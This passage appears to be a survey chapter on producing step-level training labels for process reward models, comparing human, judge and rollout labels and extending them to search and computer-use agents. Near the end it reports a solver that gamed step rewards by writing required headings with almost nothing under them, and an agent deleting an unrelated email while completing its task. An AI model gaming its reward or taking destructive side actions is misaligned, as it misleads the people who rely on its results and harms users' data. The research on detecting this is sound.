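The saving for human graders could be smaller than in the simulation, because convincing errors probably take longer to find. If a selected solution takes 1.5 times as long to grade, a 2.6-fold saving in solutions becomes a 1.7-fold saving in hours. People are also more likely to miss such errors. The simulation used a large PRM to correct a small one, whereas PRM800K's graders had to find mistakes that OpenAI's best PRM at the time had missed.

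### What this rule leaves out

The rule skews the training set toward solutions with wrong answers. Only about 13% of the solutions in PRM800K's second phase end in a correct answer. This doesn't seem to have made the large PRM overpredict errors. It was slightly biased toward labeling steps correct, perhaps because most steps before a first error are correct and have positive labels.

Errors by the program that checks answers are a bigger problem, because selection concentrates them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are right and the program wrongly rejects six of them, perhaps because the answer is written in an unusual way. Those six are only 1.5% of the 406 rejected solutions, but a good PRM will score most of them highly. If it gives high scores to five of the six and to 20 of the 400 wrong solutions, a fifth of the solutions sent to graders are correct. This share rises as the PRM improves,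 since it gives high scores to fewer wrong solutions. The wrongly rejected solutions do at least add some correct examples to the training set.

Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step never enter the ranking, even though the PRM may score them wrongly too. The face-mask solution, with its "2 days in a day", would not have reached a grader. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, and their experts found 2,221 flawed ones. Of those, 521 had right answers, so a search limited to wrong answers would have missed nearly a quarter of the flawed solutions.

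The rule also needs reference answers, which rules out most proofs and open-ended work.

Finally, the data reflect the mistakes one generator makes and the steps one PRM misjudges. Another generator may make different mistakes, and a PRM built on a different base model may misjudge other steps. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) avoids the first problem by using PaLM 2 to write both the PRM's training solutions and the ones it ranks. Still, labels on GPT-4's solutions carry over to other models fairly well. On ProcessBench, whose solutions come from 12 other models, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K had an average F1 of 56.5, and the next best PRM they tested had 42.1. The PRMs also differed in their base models and kinds of label, so training on solutions from more generators might still help.

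### Choosing by problem or by balance

Uesato and colleagues selected problems rather than individual solutions. To make the most of their budget, they had people grade solutions only for problems on which majority voting gave the wrong answer, with three solutions per problem. After cleaning, the graded solutions covered 530 problems.

This method needs no PRM, so a project can use it before it has any step labels. It also lets graders see some solutions with right answers, so they can catch trace errors on hard problems. For example, if more solutions to the baker's problem answer 11 than the correct 5, the problem qualifies, and graders may see a solution that answers 5. However, they never see a rare but convincing mistake on a problem that the solver usually gets right. Uesato and colleagues did not compare their choice with random problems, so nobody knows how much it saved.

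Zheng and colleagues wanted ProcessBench to be a fair test rather than an efficient training set. They balanced right and wrong answers, and sampled so that the weakest and strongest models would not dominate either group. A test made up of one PRM's worst mistakes would be unfair to that PRM. A test also needs many correct solutions to measure false alarms well, although having experts read them takes more expert time.

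### Choosing what the PRM is unsure about

Choosing which examples to label is called active learning. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several standard rules for this, including uncertainty sampling, which picks examples that a model is unsure about, and query by committee, which picks examples that several models disagree about. ActPRM, the method from Duan and colleagues, combines the two.

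ActPRM gives one language model many small output layers, called heads, each of which scores every step. The heads start from different random settings, and a penalty during training keeps them from drifting far from those settings, so they don't all become alike. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of the heads' scores for step $i$, and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. In the version that worked best, a solution goes to the labeler if any step up to the first predicted error satisfies

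$$\max(\mu_i,\, 1-\mu_i) < 0.95 \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_i > 0.005.$$

Take the wrong step "24 + 9 = 33" in solution B, and suppose the heads are sure about the other steps.

| Average score | Standard deviation | Sent for labeling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | No, the heads confidently reject the step |
| 0.60 | 0.002 | Yes, the average is indecisive |
| 0.97 | 0.010 | Yes, the heads disagree |
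| 0.98 | 0.002 | No, the heads confidently accept the step |

The last row shows the weakness of this approach. The PRM is confident but wrong, so ActPRM skips the solution. Convincing wrong-answer selection would catch it because the final answer doesn't match the reference. ActPRM needs no reference answer, though, and can pick out right-answer solutions with doubtful steps. The two rules find different mistakes, so a project with reference answers could use both. Selecting by uncertainty risks picking steps that are doubtful because they are ambiguous, and people may disagree about those too.

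Duan and colleagues tested ActPRM on 100,000 solutions, with the open model QwQ-32B as the labeler. With half the labels, the PRM reached the same F1 as with all of them, 67.3, and beat a PRM trained on a random selection of the same size by 3.3 points. They then applied the selection rule to 1,061,763 new solutions. It kept 563,030, which reduced the labeling by 47%. A PRM trained on 256,000 of the kept solutions did consistently better than one trained on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool.

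They also report beating a PRM trained with consensus filtering while using 6% of its labeling compute, but selecting which solutions to label explains little of that saving. They estimate that labeling a solution takes about 24,000 tokens with eight rollouts per step plus a judge's verdict, and 1,920 with the verdict alone. Dropping the rollouts therefore reduces compute 12.5-fold, while labeling 624,000 solutions instead of 860,000 reduces it by a further factor of only 1.4. They used no human graders, so they also didn't measure the saving in human time.

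Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, choose solutions using the uncertainty of the model that wrote them. From 32 solutions per problem, they take the two with right answers and the six with wrong answers that the model was most uncertain about. A PRM trained on 40,000 such examples averaged 40.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 36.7 when they chose the solutions least similar to one another. They also report checking 52% fewer steps, but this comes from a faster way of finding errors with rollouts, not from the choice of solutions.

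Han and colleagues' uncertainty score rescales the probabilities of a solution's tokens to add up to 1 and takes the entropy, $-\sum_i z_i \log z_i$. If all $n$ tokens are equally probable, the score is $\log n$, whatever that probability is. A 300-token solution with every token at 0.9 would score 5.7, while a 200-token solution with every token at 0.5 would score 5.3, so choosing high-scoring solutions may partly select for length. Han and colleagues also label every step of a right-answer solution correct. If right-answer solutions with high uncertainty are more likely to contain wrong steps, selecting them adds more of those steps to the training data, labeled as correct, and trains the PRM to accept them.

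*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* selects solutions after rollouts have labeled them, which saves training time but no labeling. If $p$ is the share of a solution's steps labeled correct, and $R$ is the average rollout success rate of those steps, the solution's score is

$$\left[\,p(1-p) + 0.05\,\right] R.$$

A solution with three correct steps out of four and $R = 0.8$ scores 0.19, while one with no wrong steps and $R = 0.95$ scores 0.05. With one base model, a PRM trained on the top-scoring tenth of the data did as well as one trained on the full set (65.5 compared with 65.1), while a random tenth reached 62.9. A second base model needed a quarter of the data to match the full set. Convincing wrong-answer solutions usually mix correct and wrong steps too, with several sound steps before the error the PRM missed.

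## Which labels train reward models that find errors

Zhang and colleagues published the best-known comparison of label sources in January 2025. They trained separate PRMs on labels from people, a model judge and rollouts. The PRM trained on human labels was the best of the three at locating errors but the worst at choosing solutions.

### How ProcessBench scores a model

Zheng and colleagues combine two accuracies in the F1 score. One, $a_{\text{err}}$, is the share of flawed solutions on which the model picks exactly the step that the experts marked, and the other, $a_{\text{cor}}$, is the share of correct solutions that it passes:

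$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

A PRM that accepts every step finds 0% of the errors and passes 100% of the correct solutions. The ordinary average of these two scores is 50, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.

The scoring is strict, so picking step 3 of solution B instead of step 2 earns no more credit than missing the error altogether. A PRM only outputs scores, so researchers take the first step below a threshold, often 0.5, as its answer. A correct solution therefore passes only if every step clears the threshold. If a PRM accepts 97% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it passes a correct nine-step solution only 76% of the time.

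The score usually reported is the average of the F1 scores on the four problem sets, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from each of the other sets.

F1 can stay nearly the same while a PRM's behavior changes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM in several stages. By the third stage, the PRM found 72.6% of the errors in MATH solutions, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of the correct solutions, down from 91.1%. F1 went from 77.2 to 77.0.

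A low score on flawed solutions can also be little better than guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that guessing from a step's position alone finds 19% of the first errors in GSM8K and MATH solutions and 23% in Omni-MATH. Two fairly small models that read the solutions, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, found between 32% and 52%, depending on the problem set.

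### Three label sources on one base model

Zhang and colleagues trained every PRM in the comparison from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For human labels they used PRM800K. For the other two sources they generated 860,000 solutions with Qwen2-Math models and labeled the same solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They also trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd data. (PRM800K has far fewer than 264,000 solutions, so the sample count presumably treats alternative steps as separate samples.)

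| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems and very poorly on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the 860,000 rollout-labeled solutions found 12.1% of the errors, fewer than guessing by position would, although guessing has the advantage that an error is known to exist. The PRM also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. This is what one would expect if the completer often fails on hard problems even from a correct prefix, because the PRM is then trained on correct steps labeled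 as wrong.

The PRM trained on the judge's labels had the opposite weakness. It passed 95.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found only 22.3% of the errors, much like the lenient judge that labeled its data. The PRM trained on human labels passed 86.3% of the correct solutions and found 29.8% of the errors. It did better than the others on olympiad problems even though all its training problems came from MATH.

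More rollout labels did not obviously help. In an earlier trial, the same team trained a PRM on at least 3 million solutions, six to eight for each of about 500,000 problems. It scored 40.2, practically the same as the PRM trained on 860,000. The two sets came from somewhat different mixes of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity.

### Why the order reverses in best-of-8

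Zhang and colleagues also had each PRM choose among eight solutions per problem on seven tests, and averaged the accuracy. The solver was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| PRM trained on human labels | 64.9 |
| PRM trained on the judge's labels | 65.3 |
| PRM trained on rollout labels | 65.9 |
| Majority voting | 66.2 |
| Best possible choice | 74.7 |

The ranking is the reverse of the one on ProcessBench, and majority voting beats all three.

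Their main explanation is that best-of-N counts only final answers. Suppose the solver's only right-answer solution to a problem has a nonsensical step, like the face-mask solution. A PRM that detects the bad step gives that solution a low score and may choose a tidier one with a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses the step chooses the right answer and is counted as correct. When the team checked the solver's right-answer solutions by hand, many had wrong steps, especially on harder problems.

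ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers and wrong steps, which can show how often PRMs miss such steps. Zhang and colleagues report the share of errors located in each problem set, and multiplying by the size of each set gives these totals:

| PRM | Errors located, out of 521 |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | 19 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 174 |
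| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (filtered labels) | 290 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (filtered labels) | 342 |

Even the PRM trained on human labels missed two-thirds of these errors. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted almost every solution that reached the right answer.

The second explanation is that some PRMs work much like ORMs because they judge a solution largely by its last step. Four of the open PRMs that the team tested gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, that step largely decides which solution is chosen. Rollout labels encourage this because the answer is already written after the last step, so a rollout can only repeat it, and the step's label is an outcome label. Human graders on PRM800K stopped at the first error, so they seldom labeled the last step of a solution with a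 wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, averaged 68.9% in best-of-8, nearly as good as the best PRM in the study (69.3%), but its F1 on ProcessBench was only 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would miss how much better the PRM is at finding errors.

The exact order in best-of-8 deserves little weight, however. Over two-thirds of the one-point gap between rollout and human labels comes from a single test, Minerva Math, where the difference is 13 of 272 problems. The scoring rule also matters about as much as the labels. Taking the minimum of the step scores instead of the product raises the PRM trained on human labels from 64.9% to 65.6%, above the 65.3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels and scored with the product.

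Better error-finding can also improve best-of-N results. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* kept the same 128,000 solutions and improved only the labels and the training on them. Best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter solver rose from 71.5% with the original rollout labels to 74.7% and then 75.9%, and the F1 scores rose too. Choosing with the reward model trained on the original labels was less accurate than taking the solver's single most likely solution (72.7%).

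### What differed besides the labels

Only the comparison between the judge and the rollouts isolates the effect of the labels, because both labeled the same solutions. The judge's lead of 46.5 to 40.1 is good evidence that its labels were better for hard problems, at least with these labeling models.

The human labels came from a different dataset, PRM800K. Its problems all come from MATH, and its solutions were generated by GPT-4 and mostly chosen because an earlier PRM had mistakenly rated them highly. Training only on MATH problems and GPT-4 solutions should have hurt the resulting PRM on ProcessBench, where the problems are more varied and the solutions come from Qwen and Llama models. But selecting convincing mistakes probably helped it. If this made the data 2.6 times as efficient, as Lightman and colleagues estimated, 264,000 selected samples might train a PRM as well as nearly 700,000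 ordinary ones.

One later result suggests that PRM800K's solutions are valuable even without their labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained on the unlabeled solutions and reached an F1 of about 48, slightly higher than Zhang's team got from 860,000 judged solutions. The comparison is loose because the base model was different and larger, but PRM800K's whole lead should not be attributed to its human graders.

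ProcessBench may also slightly favor human labels. Experts marked the first errors in its solutions, and PRM800K's graders also labeled steps up to the first error, so a PRM trained on PRM800K learns a similar standard for where a solution goes wrong. This advantage is reasonably fair, since most users want a PRM to find what an expert would call an error.

Later papers have the same difficulty. *SPRM* (November 2026) warns that the PRMs in its main experiments differ in architecture and base model as well as label source. Its PRMs trained on human labels are ReasonEval and the 7-billion-parameter PRM800K model that Zhang's team also used.

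### Why Math-Shepherd found the opposite

Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their rollout labels outperformed PRM800K in a best-of-N test on MATH, with up to 256 solutions from a LLaMA2-70B solver. They thought this was because their dataset was four times as large and because PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they were testing.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Wang's team never measured how well the PRMs located errors, and Zhang's team also found an advantage for rollout labels on best-of-N.

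The match between training data and solver probably explains some of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data and tested with a Qwen solver, the data no longer matched the solver. It scored 64.3% in best-of-8, slightly below PRM800K's 64.9%. With the minimum step score, which Wang's team had used, Math-Shepherd scored 64.9% and PRM800K 65.6%. With a 72-billion-parameter solver and the product of step scores, they were nearly equal, at 69.5% and 69.4%.

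So the 2023 result does not show that rollouts label steps more accurately than people. Wang and colleagues wrote that the mismatch might invalidate PRM800K for their models, that they had not determined the effect of noise in their own labels, and that a full comparison of human and automatic labels was still needed.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

A developer who uses rollouts has to decide how to turn eight results into a label. In the first trial by Zhang and colleagues, hard and soft labels both gave an F1 of 40.2, and hard labels did slightly better in best-of-8 (65.5% to 64.4%). The two PRMs were also trained with different loss functions, cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, so the difference may not come from the labels.

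Hard labels clearly outperformed soft labels only after consensus filtering. The team argues that a step is either right or wrong, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction a PRM has to learn. Wang and colleagues had found no such advantage, but they used unfiltered labels and judged the PRMs by how well they chose solutions, which may not have been sensitive enough to reveal one.

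The team then varied how many rollouts must succeed for a step to count as correct. They tried thresholds from one-eighth to seven-eighths on 3 million solutions, and both F1 and best-of-8 accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The most lenient rule, which accepts a step if any rollout succeeds, worked best.

The lenient rule accepts many wrong steps, but a strict rule rejects far more correct steps than the lenient one does. If the completer succeeds half the time from a correct step, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is only 0.4%, but the chance that fewer than four succeed is 36%. In a solution with several such steps, a threshold of one-half would usually place the first error too early.

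### The model trained on filtered labels

Combining rollouts with a judge produced much better PRMs than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues released two PRMs trained this way, with average F1 scores of 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. On Omni-MATH, the smaller model found 55.2% of the errors, nearly twice as many as the PRM trained on PRM800K, and accepted 83.0% of the correct solutions.

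The PRM also scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had helped label its data. When prompted, the judge scored 61.2, even with a majority vote over eight attempts. The PRM could probably surpass the judge because the filter discards most of the wrong-answer solutions in which the judge missed the error.

In best-of-8, the smaller PRM averaged 67.6% and beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks, so it did well on both kinds of test. It was less useful with solutions from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, where it averaged 69.9% and majority voting averaged 70.2%.

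Filtering cannot account for the whole improvement from the mid-40s to 73.5. The PRM trained on the roughly 344,000 solutions left after filtering the original 860,000 only matched the PRM trained on all the judge's labels, which scored 46.5. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports that the released 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on 1.5 million filtered samples. Some of the solutions in its training data also came from newer models. The extra data and newer solutions must have contributed a good deal of the improvement. When the datasets were roughly equal in size, the PRM trained on PRM800K still scored about ten points higher than the one trained on filtered labels.

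### Mixing a few human labels with many outcome labels

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Gan, Zhou and colleagues tested whether outcome labels could make up for a shortage of human step labels. They used a random fifth of PRM800K and added three times as many solutions that had only outcome labels.

Their method, RSP, treats the reasoning so far as either valid or broken. For each step $t$ the PRM predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes broken reasoning. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

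$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the PRM gives the first step of solution B a break probability of 0.02, so $p_1 = 0.98$. If it gives the wrong addition a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05, $p_2$ falls to about 0.10. If the next step went back and subtracted correctly, with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90, $p_3$ would recover to 0.91.

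Human labels train $p_t$ at each graded step, while an outcome label trains only the final $p_t$. The final $p_t$ depends on every earlier step, so the outcome label also adjusts the earlier break and repair probabilities.

Gan and colleagues compared RSP with simpler ways of using the same kinds of data, all starting from Qwen3-4B. Best-of-N accuracy is averaged over six solvers and five values of N on MATH-500. The reinforcement-learning column shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training a solver using each PRM.

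| Method | Labels used | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PRM | Human | 56.6 | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Value model | Outcome, copied to every step | 37.6 | 73.9 | 62.9 |
| Pseudo-labels | Human, outcome and the PRM's own | 2.1 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| PRM with outcome label on the last step | Human and outcome | 61.5 | 73.6 | 63.1 |
| RSP | Human only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.8 |
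| RSP | Outcome only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 61.6 |
| RSP | Human and outcome | 65.8 | 74.4 | 65.4 |

The first two rows repeat the reversal that Zhang's team found. Human labels were 19 points better for locating errors, and outcome labels were nearly 5 points better for choosing solutions. The scoring rule may explain part of the second gap, because the team ranked solutions by the PRM's last score, which favors models that predict success over models trained on human labels.

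The pseudo-labels failed. The PRM labeled the ungraded steps itself, marking a step correct if it gave the step at least a 0.9 probability of being correct, and wrong if it gave 0.1 or less. It did this from the start of training, before it had learned much from the human labels, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves. An F1 of 2.1 means that the PRM either found almost no errors or passed almost no correct solutions. With two of the six solvers, its best-of-N choices were exactly as accurate as a single random sample. No rollouts or separate judge checked the pseudo-labels, so the result is not evidence against automatic labels in general.

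More surprisingly, the outcome-only version of RSP reached an F1 of 56.2, almost equal to the 56.6 of an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels. The value model, trained on the same kind of outcome labels, reached only 37.6, presumably because it learns to label the correct first step of solution B as wrong. How a PRM uses its labels can therefore matter as much as where they came from. However, the outcome labels were unusually clean because they had been filtered with another reward model to keep only high-confidence examples.

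Human labels had their worst result in reinforcement learning. The solver averaged 59.2% before training and 63.0% after training on final answers alone. Adding the ordinary PRM, which was trained on human labels, erased that gain and left the solver at 59.0%. Only the full version of RSP clearly improved on training with final answers alone.

The paper also scores Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 70.5 on ProcessBench, three points below its developers' figure. Most of the difference is on MATH, where Gan and colleagues report 67.3, Zhang's team reports 77.6, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports 77.2 for what appears to be the same model. RSP scores 71.5 on MATH, so its apparent lead over that PRM there is doubtful. Differences of a few points between papers can easily come from how each team ran the test.

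### Whether human labels still give an advantage

Current scores put PRM800K well behind the best automatic methods.

| Model | Step labels used in training | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 56.5 |
| Noise-aware PRM, 7B | Corrected rollout labels | 57.4 |
| SCAN | Rollout labels with noise reduced | 59.1 |
| RSP, 4B | Human, plus outcome labels | 65.8 |
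| ActPRM | Labels from the judge QwQ-32B | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and a judge that agreed | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a judge that agreed | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | Not published | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | Not published | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | None, only outcome labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | Not published | 87.9 |

Stronger general models have come out since GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, so the best current score is probably higher than any in the table.

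Human labels still have an advantage over rollout labels on hard problems, though average scores can hide this. The noise-aware PRM, trained on rollout labels, scores slightly higher overall than the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, but its lead comes from GSM8K and MATH. On OlympiadBench, it scores 44.1 and accepts 60.5% of correct solutions, while the PRM800K model scores 50.7 and accepts 87.3%.

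Human labels lose their advantage when the judge is a strong reasoning model. Zhang's judge in 2025 was a model without extended reasoning, whereas Duan and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which reasons at length. The PRM they trained on its labels beat one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K by about ten points. For a developer training a PRM for competition mathematics today, a good reasoning model is the better source of bulk labels. A small set of human labels may still be worth adding, since in RSP they raised F1 from 56.2 to 65.8, but nobody has shown that a judge's labels would not have raised it as much.

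The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that automatic step labels can lag behind human annotation, citing Zhang's comparison. That is true of the labels Zhang's team tested, but no longer of the best automatic labels.

The newer results also don't show that people grade worse than models, because the human labels in these comparisons nearly always come from PRM800K, whose solutions were generated by an early GPT-4 and whose labels contain an unknown number of mistakes. A fair test would label the same recent solutions using people, a current judge model and rollouts, then train the same base model separately on each set of labels. At $2 to $8 per solution, human labels for 10,000 solutions would cost $20,000 to $80,000.

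## Step labels where final answers cannot be checked

Rollout labels need a reference answer, and so does the search for convincing solutions with wrong answers. A person can grade a step without one. Even so, models write most of the training labels in law, medicine and computer use, where often no program can check the result. Many projects in these fields give the models some substitute for an answer key.

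### One judge prompt for 14 subjects

OpenAI wrote the PRM800K instructions for people grading mathematics. Zeng and colleagues adapted similar criteria into a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which graded 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The model looks for the first BAD step. As in PRM800K, a step can be BAD because it is too hard to verify, for instance if checking it requires an obscure reference.

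In mathematics, the rule about verification mostly penalizes skipped working. In law or history, it can also penalize a true claim that rests on a little-known source, so the label reflects how easily the judge could confirm the claim rather than whether it is true.

These questions do have answer keys, and the judge saw them. To check the labels, the researchers read 30 solutions that the judge had passed and 60 that it had flagged. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the flags. When they removed both the criteria and the reference answer from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% on the first group and 62% on the second. The researchers had considered 25 of the first 30 solutions sound, so the judge now rejected at least 23 of those. Because they removed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more.

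Even these noisy labels helped. On law questions, weighting votes by the new PRM's scores gained 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for a PRM trained only on mathematics.

### Grading a search by what it finds

A search agent answers a question by alternating between reasoning and queries to a search engine. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for such agents on 109,664 steps labeled by QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B saw the correct answer, but its instructions required it to base each label on the documents the agent had retrieved, not on its own knowledge. It also had to mark an answer BAD if no successful search came before it, even if the agent had answered correctly from memory.

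Labeling continues after an error because an agent can recover from a poor query by trying a different one. A new kind of search after a failed one counts as GOOD.

The researchers graded 50 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempts) by the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. The trajectories in the dataset average 3.5 steps, so the audit probably covered about 175 labels, which gives a margin of error of more than five percentage points. In a separate audit, Claude Opus 4.7 regraded about 500 steps.

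| Kind of step | Steps | Agreement with QwQ-32B | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for reasoning to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds anything useful. They consider this a minor problem, which is fair for their agent, since such steps make up only 0.5% of the training data. But the order of the three rows suggests that agreement depends on what a judge can check a step against. A judge can compare an answer with the answer key and a query with the documents it returned, but has neither for a passage of pure reasoning, though in mathematics it can at least redo the calculation. On the agent's reasoning steps, the two models agreed little more often than the 50% expected by chance.

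PRMs that check only whether reasoning is coherent do badly here. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the PRM from Zeng's team were used to choose among sampled trajectories, the choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both models often giving high scores to plausible fabrications. Using Kim and colleagues' own PRM to weight votes among 128 candidates per question raised the answer score from 54.6 to 59.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several searches.

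### Running the code instead of matching an answer

Some programming tasks have many acceptable answers, but software can still test each one. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that expose bugs. The model reads a faulty program and must supply an input that makes the program fail, along with the correct output for that input. Many inputs would work, and the researchers check each test by running both the faulty program and a correct one.

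The team could still use rollouts to label steps. The model's reasoning has three main steps: analyzing the bug, designing the test and predicting the output. The team ran eight rollouts from each step and generally passed a step if the success rate from it was at least 90% of the rate before it. Consensus filtering with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge then kept 23,100 of the 55,200 trajectories.

People checked labels only for the test set. They inspected 450 automatic labels on 150 separate examples and corrected 46, or about 10%. The true error rate may be higher, since reviewers can miss the same errors as the model. On the corrected set, the PRM judged 77.1% of the steps correctly. Accepting every step would have scored 57%, the share of correct steps implied by the PRM's reported precision and recall.

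The team also tested when it is safe to use the PRM's scores as a reward:

| Reward for the solver | Tests that expose the bug and give the right output |
| --- | --- |
| Results of running the test | 25.2% |
| The same, plus PRM scores on every attempt | 23.3% |
| The same, plus PRM scores only on fully successful attempts | 27.7% |

When every attempt received PRM scores, the solver could learn to write the required headings with almost nothing under them. Restricting the scores to successful attempts removed the incentive to do this. Developers can't use this safeguard if they have no way to test whether an attempt succeeded. That is a good reason to be careful with step rewards on such tasks, even though they seem most needed there.

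### When a step is an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the rent in an email from the landlord. The agent searches the inbox, deletes an unrelated message by accident, opens the right email and reports the correct rent. Rollouts that start after the deletion would still reach the right answer, so the deletion would be labeled correct. Developers would also have to restore the inbox before each rollout, which they can't do once an agent has sent a real email.

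Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, draw the same contrast with mathematics, where a solver can often go back and fix a mistake. They had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, including if it breaks a policy.

Every later step that depends on an error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. In the email example, the deletion would get −1. Opening the landlord's email would get +1, because it doesn't depend on the deleted message.

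The neutral label matters more here than it did in PRM800K. Often an agent has to try an action to find out whether it will work, as when a valid web address returns an error page. Labeling such a step −1 would train the agent not to explore. Fan, Chen and colleagues report that model judges often confuse neutral steps with errors.

Their data also show that the correctness of individual steps is only loosely linked to the outcome. Depending on the set of tasks, 4% to 14% of the steps in successful trajectories were wrong, and 26% to 64% of those in failed ones were correct. The weakest agent had a fairly high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early, before its mistakes could lead to more.

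### Several acceptable actions

In solution B to the baker's problem, a grader can say that the 9 rolls the baker sold should be subtracted. But an agent looking for a flight could reasonably start with any of several websites, and a grader who has one in mind may mark the others down.

*CUARewardBench* (2025) labels only the actions that are critical to the result of a computer task. Its annotators marked 182 good and 164 bad actions, deliberately including bad actions from successful runs and good ones from failed runs. This gives clearer labels but leaves most steps unlabeled.

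*FaithMed* (2026), which trains a model to search for medical evidence, compares actions instead. A judge scores each step by criteria for its type, so searches and answers are scored differently. Training then rewards a step for scoring above the average of steps taken in a similar situation. If three searches score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, and the first two get credit. The weakness is that a step's credit depends on how the other steps score. If the third search had also scored 0.9, the one with 0.8 would fall below average and lose credit, although it was acceptable.

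### Verdicts on whole computer sessions

*OSReward* labels whole trajectories rather than individual steps. It covers 1,019 trajectories of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers, each labeled by whether the agent completed its task. Six computer-science graduate students replayed the trajectories step by step and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. Three of them judged each trajectory independently.

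The graders were unanimous on 75% of the 1,128 trajectories. Two senior reviewers from a group of three discussed each of the rest and agreed on a verdict, and the team dropped 109 trajectories with quality problems. The work took roughly 800 hours, including a final review of 373 hard cases, which found that 18 still had the wrong verdict.

Annotators also added labels to whole trajectories. They tagged each failure with its causes, such as poor planning or misreading the screen, and scored each success for efficiency and for alignment, meaning how closely the actions followed what the user wanted. A trajectory that completes its task but deletes mail the user only asked to read gets an alignment score of 0.

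The team found only one success with a score of 0 and removed it as a safety concern. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a judge would notice lasting harm in a successful trajectory. Judges struggle with the milder cases, which score 0.5. A judge that gave every trajectory full marks would average 50% across the two remaining levels, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 58.7%.

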